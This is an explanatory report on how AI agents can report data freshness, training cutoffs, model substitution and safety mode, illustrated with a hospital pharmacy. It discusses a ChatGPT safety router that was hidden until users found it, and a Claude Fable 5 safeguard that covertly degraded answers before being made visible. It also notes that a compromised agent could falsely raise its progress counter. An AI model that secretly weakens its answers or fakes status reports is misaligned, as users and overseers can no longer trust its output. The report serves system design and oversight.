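An expiry time is safer than a field such as `"fresh": true`, because the data could go stale while the message waits in a queue. With an expiry time, the receiver can compare `good_until` with its own clock when it reads the message.

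### Whether models know their training cutoff

If a nurse asks which infections amoxicillin treats, the model may answer from its training, with no database to supply a date for the information. Developers usually publish a training cutoff, and users can also ask the model for its cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compares the published and self-reported cutoffs with a measured one. The researchers asked 35 models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and used an algorithm to find the dates when a model's scores suddenly dropped.

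Developers had published a cutoff for 23 of the models. Six of these models gave the same month as the developer, and the other 17 gave an earlier date. The table shows some of these results beside those of Qian and colleagues, who measured cutoffs with 2,226 dated facts about US economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured on news | Measured on financial facts |
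|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Early 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb and Sept 2023 | Mid-2021 |
| GPT-5 | Sept 2024 | Oct 2024 | – | Third quarter of 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | Sept 2021 | Sept 2023 | – |
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024 and Jan 2025 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023 and Dec 2024 | – |

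Llama 3.3's knowledge of financial facts ended about two years before its knowledge of news, probably because a major news story appears on thousands of pages and a month-end share price on only a few. The tests for financial facts and news used different methods. Llama's result on financial facts hardly depends on where the researchers set the threshold, but GPT-4o's depends heavily on it.

A model's effective cutoff is the date at which its knowledge of a given kind of text actually ends. *Dated Data* (2024) estimated it from how well a model predicts text from each month. For models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, predictions got worse for New York Times articles from early 2020, when the collection's last web crawl ended. The effective cutoff is often earlier than the stated one. According to Pęzik and colleagues, *Dated Data* traced this to web crawls that contain a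 lot of old material and to duplicates that developers had failed to remove.

Some models' scores drop more than once. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such drops may correspond to phases of training. However, at least 13 of the 35 models, from nine companies, have a drop in February 2023. A shared cause seems more likely than nine companies having the same training schedule. The later questions may have been harder, or web data that all the companies used may have changed.

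A model can also have information about events after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) puts this at up to a few months past the cutoff and treats the release date as the only strict upper limit. An answer can still draw on information newer than the release date if the developer later adds it to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message.

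Asking about individual facts works only a little better than asking for a date. Qian and colleagues had models choose among possible values, and in a separate test choose a value and say whether they knew it or were guessing. They scored knowledge on the 1,340 facts that a model couldn't get right by repeating the previous month's figure or always answering "unchanged". GPT-5 was right on 76% of these, but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. It was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and on 61% of those it said it didn't know, where guessing would give about 27%. GPT-5 may have been correct to say it didn't know some of these facts, since picking a value from a list of four is easier than recalling it.

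The gap between models' claimed knowledge and their accuracy depends on the subject. For share prices, GPT-5 chose correctly 59% of the time but claimed to know the answer only 5% of the time. For interest-rate decisions, the models' claims roughly matched their accuracy. Llama 3.3 made the more dangerous error of overclaiming. Its accuracy fell to chance for dates after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know the answers for dates up to early 2023.

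The prompt also affects what a model claims to know. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if on a past date, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed. A field in which the model reports how far its knowledge extends would therefore depend partly on the prompt.

### Whether models know today's date

Calculating the age of information requires the current time, and a model has no clock. HTTP requires a cache without a clock to check every stored copy with the server on every use. Models have no such rule, and training gives them a rough estimate of the year.

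van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured that idea in two ways. They asked models for the year directly, and they had models continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". If the next word is "was", the model treats 1960 as past, and the year at which "was" gives way to "is" or "will" is the one its grammar implies. In models that developers had trained to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one of the cutoff of that later training data. The direct answer comes largely from this later training. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the data, a small model gave the current year as 2223.

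Putting the date in the system prompt affects the year a model gives when asked much more than it affects the model's verb tenses. Across 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, a small OLMo model trained to use such a prompt gave the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B scored 100% on the year and 53.3% on tense. Gemma 3 27B gave the right year only 29.6% of the time, though many of the target years were implausible and rejecting them may be reasonable. An agent told that it is December 2026 may therefore give the date correctly and still write about 2025 as if it were in the future.

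Models also make poor use of timestamps. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents look something up again when enough time has passed. They wrote 1,864 conversations covering 76 situations, from stock trading to archive searches, and gave each one a short, a medium and a long delay before the user's last question. People then judged whether the agent should check again or answer from what it already had.

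Guessing would match people's judgements 50% of the time. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models matched them slightly more than 55% of the time, and with timestamps none exceeded 65%. Most models checked more often when given timestamps, whether or not people saw a need to. Fewer than 4% of the passages in the Qwen3 models' written reasoning contained a timestamp. A general reminder to consider the elapsed time made little difference, but detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini. Further training on such cases helped the small open models considerably.

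All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But the researchers discarded 46% of the cases because the annotators were too unsure or divided, so even people often can't tell from a timestamp whether a fact needs checking.

### When a later event makes a stored fact false

Agents often keep notes from earlier conversations, and a later remark can make a note false without mentioning it. Suppose a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later says they have broken a leg. The injury makes the first note out of date, regardless of how recently it was recorded.

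Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios of this kind. In some, the new remark concerns the same attribute as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a flat in Portland. In others, like the broken leg, it changes something else that the old fact depends on. The researchers placed both remarks in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, mostly about other matters, and tested each scenario with three requests:

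1. A direct question: does the user still cycle to work?
2. A request that assumes the old fact: since the user cycles every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance?
3. An ordinary request: can you suggest a commute for this week?

The table gives the share of acceptable replies, averaged over both kinds of scenario.

| System | Direct question | Assumes the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
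|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

Even Gemini, which usually recognised an outdated fact when asked about it, accepted the fact in most cases where the user took it for granted. For example, a nurse who writes "since we have forty boxes, send ten to ward 6" takes the stock count for granted.

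LightMem, a separate memory system, retrieved the new remark in 77.5% of cases for the first two requests, but when it did, the reply to the second request was still wrong 99% of the time. LightMem had stored the old and new remarks side by side and rarely marked the old one as needing an update.

When new information arrives, Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMEM, decides whether to keep each affected note, mark it as stale, replace it, or record that the current state is unknown. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from the two requests that mention the old fact. On ordinary requests, CUPMEM still did much worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro without it.

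Some of the inferences are also debatable. One scenario treats a scorpion in a user's boot, driven indoors by the dry heat, as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland. The user could be on holiday, so it might be better to enter "unknown" and ask the user.

### Checking a stored fact before acting

Checking every stored fact before every action would be slow. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, check only the ones that affect what an agent is about to do. In their example, a coding agent's notes say that a branch, a separate line of development in a software project, is unprotected. The project has since protected it, and the agent is about to overwrite it. StateWise then takes these steps:

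1. It removes or changes one note at a time and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, the action depends on that note.
2. It checks whether the note still holds. For a fact that a machine can observe, such as the branch's protection, it runs a query that changes nothing. For something only the developer can settle, such as a preference, it asks.
3. It corrects the stored note, has the agent plan once more, and checks the new action before allowing it. If a necessary fact remains unresolved, the agent stops.

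On 150 coding tasks, the agent reached a correct and safe outcome 80.7% of the time when the important note was right and 38.7% when it was wrong. Deleting the wrong note raised the rate only to 45.3%, because the agent then lacked information it needed. With StateWise, the agent started from the wrong note and succeeded 93.3% of the time. This is higher than the rate with a correct note, so some of the improvement must come from the other checks.

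A simpler remedy is to tell the agent to inspect the current state before acting and let it decide what to refresh. The agent inspected the state in only 105 of 150 runs and succeeded in 42.0% of the 150. StateWise succeeded in 88.7% of runs in the same comparison.

The tests were simpler than real use. Each case had one faulty note, simulated developers answered the questions, and someone had specified in advance which query could check each kind of fact. The pharmacy would have to specify such queries for its stock, and a query can't check what is on a shelf unless a sensor records it.

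### Which fields need judgement

Ordinary software should fill in most of the freshness fields, because a model's answers about dates are unreliable even when the correct date is in its prompt.

| Field | Who can fill it in | How exact it is |
|---|---|---|
| Times of fetching, answering and issuing the record | Agent host | Exact, if the clocks agree |
| Time of the count | Stock database, copied unchanged | Exact, if staff enter when they counted as well as when they typed |
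| Age | Agent host or receiver | Exact |
| Training cutoff | Agent host, from the developer's documentation | An exact copy, but only a rough guide to what the model knows |
| Lifetime of a count | Pharmacist | A forecast that later counts can test |
| Whether the count still holds | A sensor or a recount | As good as the check |
| When a fact in a letter or article was true | Model or person, if the text gives no clear date | A judgement |
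| Whether another event has made a fact false | Model or person | A judgement |

Suppose a nurse had written to the agent at 09:15 that ward 6 was taking all the amoxicillin for a transfer. At 09:20 the count was 20 minutes old and, by the HTTP rule, still fresh. Every timestamp was correct, but only a reader who connected the message with the count could tell that the shelf was probably empty. The model can make that connection, though the STALE results suggest that it often won't. A sensible rule is to let the model's judgement end a count's validity early but never extend it. A mistaken judgement could then lead to an unnecessary recount, but it couldn't keep an old count in use past its normal expiry.

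## Which safety mode the system is in

The nurse can use past results to judge how far to trust a confidence of 0.90 or an eight-hour-old count, but only while the pharmacy's system is working as usual. The safety mode covers restrictions, substitutions and reduced permissions, which can change how the system works.

### What the term covers

"Safety mode" can refer to at least five conditions, and some of them are invisible to a person who has only the reply.

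| Condition | What happens | Example in the pharmacy | What the nurse sees without a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined request | The system gives no answer | The agent won't answer a question about toxic doses | A refusal or a blank reply |
| Substitute model | Another model answers | Model-b answers a question meant for model-a | An ordinary reply |
| Reduced permissions | The agent can take fewer actions | The agent can look up stock but not order it | Nothing, until an order fails |
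| Quarantine | The operator cuts the agent off from other systems | Staff isolate the agent while they investigate a wrong order | Silence, or an old reply |
| Covert reduction in quality | A safeguard deliberately weakens the answer | The agent gives a poorer answer than it could | An ordinary reply |

These conditions last for different lengths of time. A refusal covers one request, a substitution may last for a whole conversation, and reduced permissions stay in force until someone restores them. A mode field therefore needs a scope, much as a confidence figure needs a target. Gosmar and colleagues' draft protocol has its own list of such conditions, which it calls governance states.

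Hosts sometimes switch models for reasons other than safety. If model-a is overloaded and the host sends the nurse's question to model-b, the `answered_by` field has to change, but the safety mode stays the same.

A system's stated safety mode can be wrong, as when testers falsely told agents that they were in a simulation. But in two disputes from 2025 and 2026, users complained that nobody had told them which mode the system was in.

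### ChatGPT's safety router

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon use ChatGPT's router for safety as well. The router already chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model to suit the conversation. If the system detected signs of acute distress, for example, it would now send the conversation to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

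Users discovered the new routing before OpenAI announced it. Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* dates the discovery to 27 September, when technical data from ChatGPT showed prompts going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The next day, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, posted an explanation (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He wrote that OpenAI had started testing the system, that it worked message by message, that any switch from the default model was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

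By then the routing covered more than acute distress. Turley described its scope as "sensitive and emotional topics", and The Decoder reported, citing Lex's tests, that harmless personal messages often triggered it, as did questions about the model's own persona. These tests show that ordinary messages could cause a switch, but not how often they did across ChatGPT's users.

Paying subscribers were especially angry. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they could not turn the routing off, and that one called the model menu "basically UI theater". OpenAI had chosen reasoning models as substitutes because it expected better answers from them, so the substitute was not necessarily worse. But a user who had picked a model for its style, or was comparing two models, could no longer rely on the model name at the top of the screen.

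OpenAI's promise to name the model on request was a poor substitute for a notice. A user has to suspect a switch before asking about it. Because the routing worked message by message, the question might also go to a different model from the one that wrote the previous reply. Lex's tests suggest that questions about the model itself could trigger the router, so asking might cause a switch. A field attached to every reply avoids these problems.

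### Claude Fable 5's visible and hidden safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but adds extra safeguards. The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests and stop Fable from answering them. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's output to copy its abilities).

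When one of these classifiers was triggered in Anthropic's apps, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, which is called a fallback. In its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic promised to tell users about every fallback and said that more than 95% of sessions had none.

Anthropic treated requests about building the most advanced language models differently. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage from the system card, the safety document that came with the model. The passage covered work such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training large models. Fable would still answer these requests, but safeguards that would "not be visible to the user" would limit how useful its answers were. These safeguards could include changing the user's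 prompt, steering the model's activations, and adjusting the model with a small amount of extra training.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to roughly 30% of their requests, or about 3% if they sent ten times the average.

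Goldman (2026) collected reactions to the policy in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that this "secret sabotage" supported the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, feared for research that applies AI to diseases such as cancer.

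Howard's and Neyshabur's objections apply to any restriction on AI research, whether or not users can see it. Lambert objected mainly to the secrecy. In Interconnects, he called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use the visible safeguards, and asked why it had not built a similar classifier for AI research.

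According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company imposed the restriction partly because it was concerned about helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already banned the use of Claude to develop competing models, but the ban would not stop the people most willing to break it. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also concerned about national security and did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries catch up with the United States and its allies in AI chips and the software that runs on them.

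On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. The restriction stayed in place, but requests about frontier AI development would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8, as cyber and biology requests already did. A day later, Anthropic revised the system card and recorded the change in a list of corrections at the front.

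The revised card still reports that early prototypes of the hidden version caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The version Anthropic launched did not increase that distress compared with the unrestricted model. A user who saw such failures without a notice would probably have taken them for ordinary mistakes.

### The argument over hiding a safeguard

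Anthropic defended its original choice of a hidden safeguard in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company argued that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which allowed Anthropic to release the model quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests that trigger a safeguard by mistake).

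In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains why visible safeguards lead to more false positives. A notice tells every user, including hostile ones, when a request has triggered the classifier. To keep the safeguard effective, the developer has to make it cover a wider range of requests, including more harmless ones.

Visible safeguards did catch harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade the day after the release, though it got a normal answer soon afterwards. Because the downgrade was visible, a user could notice the mistake and publish it. Nobody outside Anthropic could have found a similar mistake in the hidden safeguard or checked Anthropic's claim that it had "very few false positives".

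Mowshowitz accepts the case for narrow safeguards but thinks hiding them was a serious error, because people then worry about many more requests than the safeguards affect. As an illustration, a hidden safeguard might affect 0.03% of requests but leave people worried about 3%. Mowshowitz would rather have a visible safeguard that downgrades 0.3% of requests.

Suppose a researcher asks Fable how to speed up a training program, and the suggested change slows it down. The idea may have been bad, or the model may have made an ordinary error. If safeguards are hidden, one of them may also have deliberately lowered the quality of the answer, so the failed experiment is weaker evidence about the idea. Visible safeguards let the researcher rule this out when no notice appears.

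Evaluators have the same problem on a larger scale, and visible fallbacks have already caused them trouble. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter *The Batch*, describes how independent testers struggled to tell which model they had tested. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Testers who wanted to score Fable alone had to search the logs and separate out the tasks that Opus 4.8 had answered.

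How a tester handled refusals could greatly change a score. Vals AI, a testing company, gave Fable 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable's safeguards had declined. Counting those refusals as failures reduced the score to 55.56% and moved Fable from second place to 94th. The two scores describe what a user would get with fallback switched on or off, but neither measures how much science the underlying model knows.

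Anthropic compared the same model with and without Fable's safeguards on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. Mythos 5, the version without them, scored 88.0%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of its trials falling back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%. Anyone who saw only Fable 5's score would underestimate the unrestricted model and might wrongly attribute the whole result to one model.

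If a system logs each switch, testers can at least separate the results. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports a pass rate for Fable of 22.8% on the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% on those its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the difference between the models, but it does show that one average would mix two kinds of result. If a safeguard weakens answers without leaving a log entry, testers can't separate the affected results from the rest. A safeguard that affects 0.03% of traffic would hardly change scores on a general benchmark, but a benchmark for AI research could contain many of the requests that the safeguard targets.

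A safeguard that acts only on selected requests belongs in a record of the system's current state because it makes the model behave differently from the one that people tested. Mowshowitz points out that every AI company inhibits some of its models' outputs in ways users can't see, and that even the companies don't fully understand what their training has inhibited. But training affects the model wherever it runs, so tests of the model measure those effects too.

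Concealment also undermines the mode field for everyone else. A provider that wants to hide one mode has to report "normal" whenever that mode is active, because a blank field would reveal it. Every other user who reads "normal" must then consider that it might mean "normal or secretly restricted". Hiding a safeguard can let the provider make it narrower, but people can then no longer trust the mode field.

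Making restrictions visible has a drawback, which Anthropic acknowledged when it told Goldman that users might experience more false positives as it refined the classifiers. But a user affected by a false positive gets a labelled answer from a weaker model, or a refusal with a reason, and can decide what to do next. That seems better than being slightly less likely to face a restriction but having no way to tell when it happens.

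### What a visible fallback looks like

Claude's apps now show a notice when the model switches and label the reply with the name of the model that answered. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains how this works for two later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5, for example, falls back to Opus 5 on some questions about virology and toxicology. The less capable model then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching so that the conversation pauses instead.

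The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a fallback. If the pharmacy ran its agent on such a model, the agent might open a toxicology report while answering a nurse's innocent question, and the report might cause a different model to write the reply.

A program can't rely on a notice on a screen. It uses the model through an API, an interface for software, and reads the fields in each response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes the ones that matter here:

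- `stop_reason` gives the reason the response ended. The value "refusal" means that a classifier declined the request.
- `stop_details.category` gives the policy area behind a refusal. The named areas are `cyber`, `bio`, `frontier_llm`, `reasoning_extraction` (requests for the model's internal reasoning) and `general_harms`.
- `model`, at the top level of the response, names the model that produced the returned message.
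- A `fallback` block marks the point where one model's output gives way to another's. It names both models and the reason for the change.
- `usage.iterations` lists every attempt. A declined attempt appears as a `message`, and the substitute's attempt appears as a `fallback_message`.

By default, the API returns the refusal and leaves the next step to the developer. A developer can ask for automatic fallback instead, either to a model that Anthropic recommends for the category or to as many as three named models in order. With fallback switched on, a shortened response to the pharmacy might look like this:

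```json
{
  "model": "model-b",
  "stop_reason": "end_turn",
  "content": [
    {"type": "fallback",
     "from": {"model": "model-a"},
     "to": {"model": "model-b"},
     "trigger": {"type": "refusal", "category": "bio"}},
    {"type": "text", "text": "The pharmacy has forty boxes."}
  ],
  "usage": {"iterations": [
    {"type": "message", "model": "model-a"},
    {"type": "fallback_message", "model": "model-b"}
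  ]}
}
```

Here a classifier declined the request to model-a under the biology category, and model-b answered. The `stop_reason` is "end_turn" because model-b finished normally, so a program that checks only that field would miss the substitution.

Several other responses are easy to misread:

| What the response contains | Possible misreading | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP status 200 and no text | The request succeeded and the answer is blank | A classifier declined the request |
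| A refusal with a null category | The reason is still to come, or there was no refusal | The refusal fits none of the named categories |
| No fallback block | The requested model answered | The API may have sent this turn straight to the substitute |
| A `fallback_message` entry | The substitute answered | The substitute may have declined too, in which case `stop_reason` is "refusal" |
| The requested model's name at the start of a streamed reply | That model wrote the whole reply | A classifier may have stopped it midway, and another model may have finished |

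A successful web request normally returns HTTP status 200, and server faults return codes in the 500s. A monitoring program that counts faults would therefore report a healthy service even if a classifier declined every request. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert on the gap between the two.

The same confusion can affect test scores. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, handles refusals. By default, a refused task typically scores zero, the same as a task the model attempted and failed. Testers can turn on a setting that raises an error instead.

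A null category is a normal, permanent value. A program that detects refusals by looking for a category will miss some, so it should check `stop_reason` instead. For a successful fallback, Anthropic's example includes the category in the fallback block, but UK AISI states that the API doesn't report it. The two documents may describe different versions of the API. Either way, a receiver should be able to work without a category.

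A fallback block marks the handoff to another model (an event), so it can be missing while the substitution (a state) continues. After a fallback, the API remembers for about an hour which model answered, and it can send later turns of the conversation directly to that model. This avoids repeating an attempt that a classifier would probably decline again. No model declines those turns, so their responses have no fallback block.

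If the nurse asks a second question, the pharmacy's software therefore has to look for other signs: a `fallback_message` entry, no `message` entry for model-a, and model-b's name in the `model` field. The API may try model-a again at any time, so the software has to work out the mode for every reply.

One agent can also be in several modes at once. The fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls made from inside a tool, so an agent's main model may have a substitute while a helper that it calls simply receives refusals. The API's fields also leave out permissions, which the hospital's own software controls. The pharmacy's record might therefore need a list:

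```json
"safety_mode": [
  {"value": "read_only", "applies_to": "agent",
   "written_by": "agent_host"},
  {"value": "substitute_model", "applies_to": "this_answer",
   "reason": "bio", "written_by": "model_provider"}
]
```

Only the provider knows that its classifier declined a request, so the agent host can only copy the provider's entry. Under the original policy for Fable 5, the host would have had no such entry to copy.

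### A mode change on Air France 447

People may not take in a system's mode even when it is displayed accurately. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. France's air accident investigator, the BEA, examined how the crew responded when the flight controls changed mode.

On an Airbus A330, computers translate the pilots' side-stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, using rules called control laws. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) explains two of these laws. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too large an angle and lose lift. In normal law, the computers limit that angle, which prevents a stall even if a pilot holds the stick all the way back. In alternate law, that protection is gone and the pilots have only a stall warning.

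At ten past two in the morning, ice crystals probably blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The computers compare three speed measurements, and when these no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected and the controls changed from normal to alternate law. According to FlightGlobal, the cockpit monitor displayed "ALTN LAW (PROT LOST)". Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot who was not flying called out the loss of the speed readings and then "alternate law protections". The same pilot mentioned the change of law again a few seconds later, while reading out the messages in a disorganised way.

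The pilot flying kept raising the nose. The stall warning began within a minute of the disconnection and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The BEA considers it possible that the pilot flying was "not fully aware" of the change of law and what it implied. If so, he may have relied on the common belief that the aircraft could not stall, and the warning would then have made no sense to him.

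This is an inference from the flight recordings, and the BEA gives other possible reasons for the pilot's actions. Two brief stall warnings just after the disconnection may have made the later one seem unreliable. Another alarm was sounding at the same time. Guidance bars on the pilot's display indicated a nose-up command, and he may have thought that the aircraft was flying too fast. The accident shows that a crew may not act on a mode even when it is displayed and read aloud, but it doesn't prove that a missed mode change caused the crash.

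A hidden condition could also switch off the stall warning. When the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, the system treated its measurements of the wings' angle as invalid, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deep in a stall. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid again and the warning came back. The warning had stopped because the system lacked valid measurements, but a pilot could easily have taken the silence to mean that the danger had passed.

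A missing safety mode should likewise count as "unknown", never as "normal". A list of what the mode removes is more useful than its name, although the A330's message did include the loss of protection. In the pharmacy, having the ward's scheduling program check for `read_only` and hold back the reservation is safer than relying on a busy nurse to notice the word.

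## How the record is structured and who may write to it

The ward's scheduling program can hold back a reservation only if it can find the mode and has a rule for choosing which entry to use when two sources disagree. Two proposals from 2026 approach this differently. The Agent Status Protocol (ASP), published by Gosmar and colleagues in October, describes an agent's condition over time and sets rules for the sources that report on it. *MARC* (c4tz, 2026) proposes a format that describes a single decision, such as whether to answer a question or ask for more detail.

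Neither ASP nor MARC is a standard. ASP is at version 0.1. MARC is an Internet-Draft, a type of working document that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) uses to develop internet standards. Its author, identified only as c4tz, submitted the current version as an individual on 3 May 2026, and the IETF has not endorsed it. That version was due to expire on 4 November 2026, and there seems to be no later one.

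### The five dimensions of ASP

Twenty agents form 190 pairs, and in any pair one agent may be waiting for another whose condition it can't see. Under ASP, agents send short messages to a status server, which the hospital would run for its own agents. The server keeps each agent's current state and passes every change to observers, such as a dashboard or the ward's scheduling program.

ASP divides an agent's state into five dimensions that can change independently:

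| Dimension | What it describes | Standard states | The pharmacy agent, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Whether the agent is running and has work | 12 | `busy` |
| Health | How well it can do its work | 9 | `degraded` |
| Task | The progress of one task | 14 | `awaiting-approval` for an order |
| Floor | Its turn to speak in one conversation between agents | 8 | `requesting-floor` |
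| Governance | The restrictions on it | 5 | `sandboxed` |

An agent has one lifecycle state, one health state and one governance state, but a separate task state for each task and a separate floor state for each conversation. A single list of every combination of the first three would need up to 12 × 9 × 5 = 540 entries. A 2004 specification for agent platforms had only one dimension of state, so it couldn't describe an agent as both active and degraded.

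The conditions grouped under "safety mode" in the previous section fall into three ASP dimensions. A declined request is a task state, `rejected`. Reduced permissions and isolation are governance states, `sandboxed` and `quarantined`. Switching to a smaller model is one example of the health state `degraded`, so a program that reads only the governance state would miss it. The standard states also leave out details that the program needs. It can't tell from `sandboxed` that the agent can't reserve stock, or from `degraded` which model is answering.

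ASP messages must not contain prompts, answers or user data, so that the status server doesn't become a second store of sensitive material. They also have no standard field for confidence in an answer. The draft's only "confidence" value is in an example alert, where 0.92 is a security monitor's confidence in its suspicion about another agent.

### When an agent falls silent

An agent that has crashed can't report the crash. ASP therefore has each agent send a regular message called a heartbeat. The agent declares the interval between heartbeats, from 1 to 300 seconds, when it registers. If 2.5 intervals pass without any message from the agent, the server changes the agent's lifecycle state to `unreachable`, even if other components have sent messages about it.

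Gosmar and colleagues use the example of an agent called Web Browser with a ten-second interval. They give the first and last times below, and the middle two follow from the interval.

1. At 17:01:39, the server receives the agent's last message. The agent's state is `busy`.
2. By 17:01:49, a heartbeat is due, but none arrives. The server takes no action, because networks sometimes lose a message.
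3. By 17:01:59, the next one is due. It doesn't arrive either, and the server allows five more seconds for delays.
4. At 17:02:04, 25 seconds have passed since the last message. The server marks the agent `unreachable` and sends the change to the dashboard, with the reason `no-heartbeat-25s`.

For those 25 seconds, the dashboard may show `busy` for an agent that has already crashed. If the agent declares the longest interval, this can last twelve and a half minutes. An observer that knows the interval can therefore calculate how long a false `busy` might last, just as the time limits on aircraft codes limit how long a good code can remain after a fault occurs.

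The server keeps displaying the agent's last known task but marks it as stale, because the task may no longer be in progress. Any new message from the agent ends the `unreachable` state. An agent can also register a web address for the server to test when heartbeats stop. If the agent responds, the fault is probably in its reporting rather than in the agent.

### When an agent is running but stuck

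Heartbeats can continue after useful work has stopped, particularly if a separate part of the program sends them. To address this, ASP offers an optional counter, `progressSeq`, which the agent raises whenever it completes a step, such as a model or tool call. The agent also declares how long it can reasonably go without completing a step.

Suppose the pharmacy agent declares a limit of 120 seconds. At 10:05:00 it completes step 318 and sends a query to the stock database, which never replies. The heartbeats keep arriving, each with the state `healthy` and the number 318. At 10:07:00 the server changes the agent's health to `stalled`. The first heartbeat with a higher number restores the state the agent reports. A task that is waiting for someone's approval doesn't trigger the rule, because no progress is expected.

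The counter measures activity, not useful progress. An agent that keeps repeating the same failed query completes a step each time, so the server never marks it as stalled. ASP's optional time limit for a task would eventually catch this agent. The counter is also a self-report, so a compromised agent could keep raising it while doing nothing.

### Which source prevails

Each ASP message can name its source, which may be the agent itself, a supervisor (the software that runs the agent's process), a guardrail (a component that screens its output), an operator, a peer or the server. The sender must also present a credential, so an agent can't gain authority by labelling its message "operator". The server records both the named source and the credential.

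The draft has no single ranking for every kind of disagreement:

| Dimension | Rule | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | The server's `unreachable` and a supervisor's `crashed` replace the agent's last report until the agent sends a new one | The last report was `busy`, but the agent's process has ended |
| Health | A peer's observation appears beside the agent's own report | The agent reports `healthy`, but three calls from the ward's program have timed out |
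| Governance | An operator outranks a guardrail, and a guardrail outranks the agent | The agent reports `normal`, but a guardrail has quarantined it |

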